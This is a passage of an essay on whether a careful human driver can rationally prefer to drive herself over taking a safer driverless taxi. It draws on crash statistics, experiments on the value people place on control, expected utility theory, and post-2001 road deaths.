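One failure should count for more when a system has a short record. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association surveys in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63 per cent in October 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018. They link the rise partly to deaths involving Tesla's and Uber's technology, and consider such reactions outsized. That seems harsh on the public, at least in Uber's case. Its test cars had driven only a few million miles when one killed a pedestrian in Arizona in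 March 2018, while Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death. One death can't establish a rate, but it was a bad sign, and no company then had a long enough record to be very reassuring. Fear of Waymo's cars is harder to justify in 2026.

How much doubt about the safety data would justify the careful driver in driving herself? Suppose she has 1.5 injury crashes per million miles. She thinks that either Waymo's figure of 0.67 is right, or the data are badly wrong and the system is only as good as the average driver, at 3.77. If she gives the second case a probability *p*, she should expect 0.67 + 3.10*p* crashes per million miles in the taxi. This exceeds 1.5 only if *p* is above about 27 per cent. That is a lot of doubt about a record that the insurers' researchers broadly confirmed, but it could be a modest amount for a company that doesn't publish its mileage.

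People sometimes rely more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported this tendency in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". In one task, people who had guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph changed their guess more in response to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This conflicts less than it seems to with evidence that people distrust algorithms, because Logg's participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail. The effect was also weaker when people were choosing between the algorithm's judgement and their own, and when they were experts. Both conditions apply to a driver with twenty years of experience who has to choose between herself and a machine.

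Doubts about driverless cars seem to reflect more than a general fear of AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their views on AI. The groups that worried more about AI also worried more about dangerous driving in their communities. But whether people thought AI drove better or worse than humans depended on how much they trusted AI, not how much they worried about it. Evidence might therefore change their minds, though a survey taken at one time can't show whether it would.

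### Wanting to decide

Researchers have to separate a preference for control from people's beliefs about the odds. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) did this with a quiz in *The Control Premium*. Participants estimated how likely they were to answer their own questions correctly and how likely a partner was to answer the partner's questions correctly. They then chose to bet on either one of their own questions or one of their partner's.

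If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the choices. They did so in 64.9 per cent. With accurate beliefs, the figure would have been about half, so overconfidence explains roughly 6 percentage points of the excess and a liking for control explains the other 8 or 9. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of the expected winnings.

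People differ widely around this average. In their 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues identified 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule. By their stricter measure, 45 of these people paid nothing for control, 18 paid something, and 6 paid to avoid it. In a large online sample, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) also found a preference for making one's own choices that varied widely between people.

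Owens and colleagues also checked whether participants bet on themselves only because they were unsure about their partners. They gave some people extra information, including the partner's score on a practice quiz. The average premium per person didn't fall, but across all choices the excess of bets on oneself nearly disappeared in the best-informed group. In the working paper, they attribute this to a few people who often bet on their partners. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is still weaker than one would like.

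*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) used a more elaborate method. A participant, the "principal", could either choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or give that right to an "agent". More effort made success more likely but cost money. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let the agent take over. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and giving it away should be equally attractive to her, and each is a gamble with known odds and prizes.

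The experimenters later asked her what guaranteed payment would be worth as much to her as each gamble, without mentioning where the gambles came from. If she cared only about the payoffs, she should value the two gambles in a pair equally. If she instead valued the gamble from keeping control at 140 points and the one from giving it up at 160, she was giving up 20 points to stay in control. The 69 principals valued the gambles from giving up control 16.7 per cent more on average than those from keeping it, and 83 per cent of principals put a positive value on deciding. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and got very similar results for individuals.

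Principals might have wanted power over the agent, or disliked being subject to another person's choices. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested these explanations in France and Japan by replacing the agent with a computer program in some sessions. People still paid to decide, and the only significant motive was self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. The preference therefore doesn't depend on the alternative being another person. However, the program chose its effort at random, so the experiment can't show how people value control when the alternative is a machine that is good at the task.

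People may be willing to use an algorithm if they keep a small amount of control over it. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. In one study, about a third chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three quarters did when they could adjust each one by up to ten points on a hundred-point scale. Tightening the limit further made little difference to how many chose it.

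*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* interprets people's preference for an algorithm they can adjust as a wish to be an author of the result. If they had instead wanted to correct the algorithm's worst errors, they should have minded tight limits on their adjustments much more than they did. A taxi company could give passengers who want this kind of authorship some say by letting them choose a gentler ride or a longer gap behind the car in front, while the system prevents any choice that would make the trip more dangerous.

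### Control as part of the outcome

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, allows a preference for control. In this theory, each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The theory's axioms require preferences to be consistent. For example, someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* must also prefer *A* to *C*. None of the axioms limits what an outcome can include.

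Giving up some money or health to keep control can be rational, because "she arrived safely after driving herself" and "she arrived safely after a taxi drove her" can be different outcomes with different utilities. Bartling and colleagues similarly model a person's utility as depending on her own payoff, the other person's payoff and who held the right to decide. Keeping control at the expense of money or health seems like a mistake when those are the only things counted, as is often the case in economics.

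The Case B driver, for example, values control at 5 units a year and, on the simplest assumptions, loses only 3.2 units in safety by keeping it. She can know that the taxi is safer and still drive herself without violating any axiom.

The obvious objection is that dividing outcomes in this way could excuse any choice. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to sightseeing in Rome, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice could reply that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. That removes the circle, but if everyone may divide outcomes like this, the axioms no longer rule anything out.

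Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. Driving a mountain road and being driven along it easily meet this condition, since philosophical accounts of agency give several reasons to care about the difference. It is hard to think of any reason to care whether the taxi's number plate ends in a seven. But the axioms don't settle which preferences are reasonable, so we have to judge that separately. And even if a preference for control can be reasonable, someone who refused the taxi out of fear can always claim afterwards that she preferred to be in control.

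### Telling a preference from an excuse

One test is whether the preference survives accurate information. In the working paper by Owens and colleagues, one group chose between the questions without estimating any odds and bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of choices. The other groups saw their own estimates on the screen as they chose, and bet on themselves in 59.9 per cent of choices. Those estimates would have justified doing so in 56.3 per cent. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it suggests that seeing the odds weakens the preference without removing it. The careful driver could try the same test by writing down her likely crash rate and the taxi's before she decides. If she then no longer minds the taxi, her reluctance came from a false belief.

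A person with a rational preference for control should also place a reasonably stable value on it. In the quiz, 82 per cent of participants chose as if control were worth a fixed amount to them. They bet on themselves when this meant giving up less than that amount, and on their partner when it meant giving up more. When the odds differed by more than 20 percentage points, people almost always took the better bet. The value can vary between situations, and Bartling and colleagues found that it rose with the amount at stake. But if someone says she would ride in a car that drives twice as safely as she does, then asks for one four times as safe once that car is available, she probably hasn't given her real reason for refusing. A person might refuse on principle to trade safety against control, but she would then have to explain why she trades safety against convenience whenever she drives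 to the shops.

The preference should also apply to other cases in which she gives up control. Taxis with human drivers are the best comparison, because the passenger could have driven herself. In the last experiment by Shariff and colleagues, people wanted, on average, a human ride-sharing driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers, but a driverless car to be safer than 79 per cent. The passenger gives up the wheel in both cases, so disliking that can't easily explain the 11-point difference, though she can at least ask a human driver to slow down.

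Part of the explanation may be betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect us. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. In the same study, people willingly chose a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working over one with only a 1 per cent chance of not working but a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself.

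If the harm a vaccine can cause is as bad as the disease, someone certain to be exposed to the disease faces a 2 per cent risk with the less effective vaccine, the one they chose, and about 1.01 per cent with the other. But everyone who takes a vaccine risks being harmed by it, while only people exposed to the disease benefit from its protection. Someone with less than a 1 per cent chance of exposure would therefore be right to choose the less effective vaccine. A frequent driver is more like the person certain to be exposed, because she faces traffic whether or not she hands over control. It seems reasonable to punish a careless maker of safety equipment more severely, but it is hard to see why anyone should accept twice the risk of dying just to avoid being betrayed.

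Flying and surgery are weaker tests of whether someone's aversion to losing control is consistent, because a passenger who can't fly a plane and a patient who can't operate have no skill of their own to set aside. Someone can accept both and still consistently want to drive. But if she says she can't bear to have her life in anyone else's hands, and then sleeps soundly on a flight, she must be objecting to something else.

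### What the careful driver pays

If the careful driver passes all of these tests, we can estimate how much risk her preference adds, leaving aside fares and waiting. Rafe and colleagues cite the federal estimate of American road deaths in 2025, which works out to roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 12,000 miles of average driving involves about a 1 in 7,600 chance of a death.

Assume, as for the ten-mile trip earlier, that a driverless car would avoid 80 per cent of these deaths, that half of the risk falls on other people, and that preventing a death is worth $13 million. The $13 million comes from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Counting injuries might again triple the totals.

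| Yearly cost of driving 12,000 miles instead of handing over | Average driver | Careful driver, 2.5 times safer than average |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only, risk to herself | $690 | $170 |
| Deaths only, risk to other people | $690 | $170 |
| With injuries, risk to herself | About $2,100 | About $500 |
| With injuries, risk to other people | About $2,100 | About $500 |

For someone who drives about 400 hours a year, the danger to herself from keeping control is equivalent to losing about $1.30 an hour if she is a careful driver, and about $5 if she is an average one. Someone who enjoys driving could easily think it worth $1.30 an hour, which is less than many people pay to park. An average driver who hates her commute accepts about four times as much risk for something she doesn't enjoy.

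What the careful driver pays to keep control depends heavily on how many deaths the system avoids. If it avoided only 60 per cent, it would be exactly as safe as she is, and keeping control would cost her nothing. If it avoided 90 per cent, the cost would rise by half. People also value their safety differently, so a mother of three might reasonably double these figures.

Her preference can justify only the risk to herself. If driving is worth $700 a year to her, that outweighs the $500 of danger she accepts for herself, but not the $1,000 total once the danger she imposes on strangers is included. Driving then serves her own interests but leaves people worse off overall, as it did for the Case B driver.

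In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts roughly a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He inferred this from the risks society already tolerated, which may not be the ones people would choose. Later researchers, including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, argued that other factors, such as how much people dread a danger, explain much of the difference. His figure is therefore doubtful, but the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk still supports giving the careful driver more freedom to risk her own safety than a pedestrian's. It gives her no special reason to refuse the taxi, since she would be choosing that risk too.

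### The roads after September 2001

The best-known estimate of the harm such fears can do across a whole country concerns flying. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided planes, and some of them drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths with those of earlier years and estimated in 2004 that about 350 extra people had died in the last three months of 2001. In 2006 he estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over twelve months, several times the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

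Jenny Su and colleagues questioned Gigerenzer's explanation in 2009, arguing that national figures didn't show the increase in driving it depends on. They found that road deaths had risen in the Northeast, nearest to most of the destruction, and that more of the drivers in fatal crashes there had received citations for alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Any estimate of the extra deaths also depends on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, which nobody can observe. Some people probably died because they or somebody else drove instead of flying, but the figure of 1,500 is uncertain.

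It is also unclear whether these travellers minded losing control. Most had flown before without objecting to the pilot, but now they feared hijackers. That fear was reasonable in the first weeks, when nobody knew whether more attacks would follow, but it became less reasonable with every month that passed safely. If Gigerenzer is right about the cause, those who kept driving also put other people at risk, including many who had never thought of flying.
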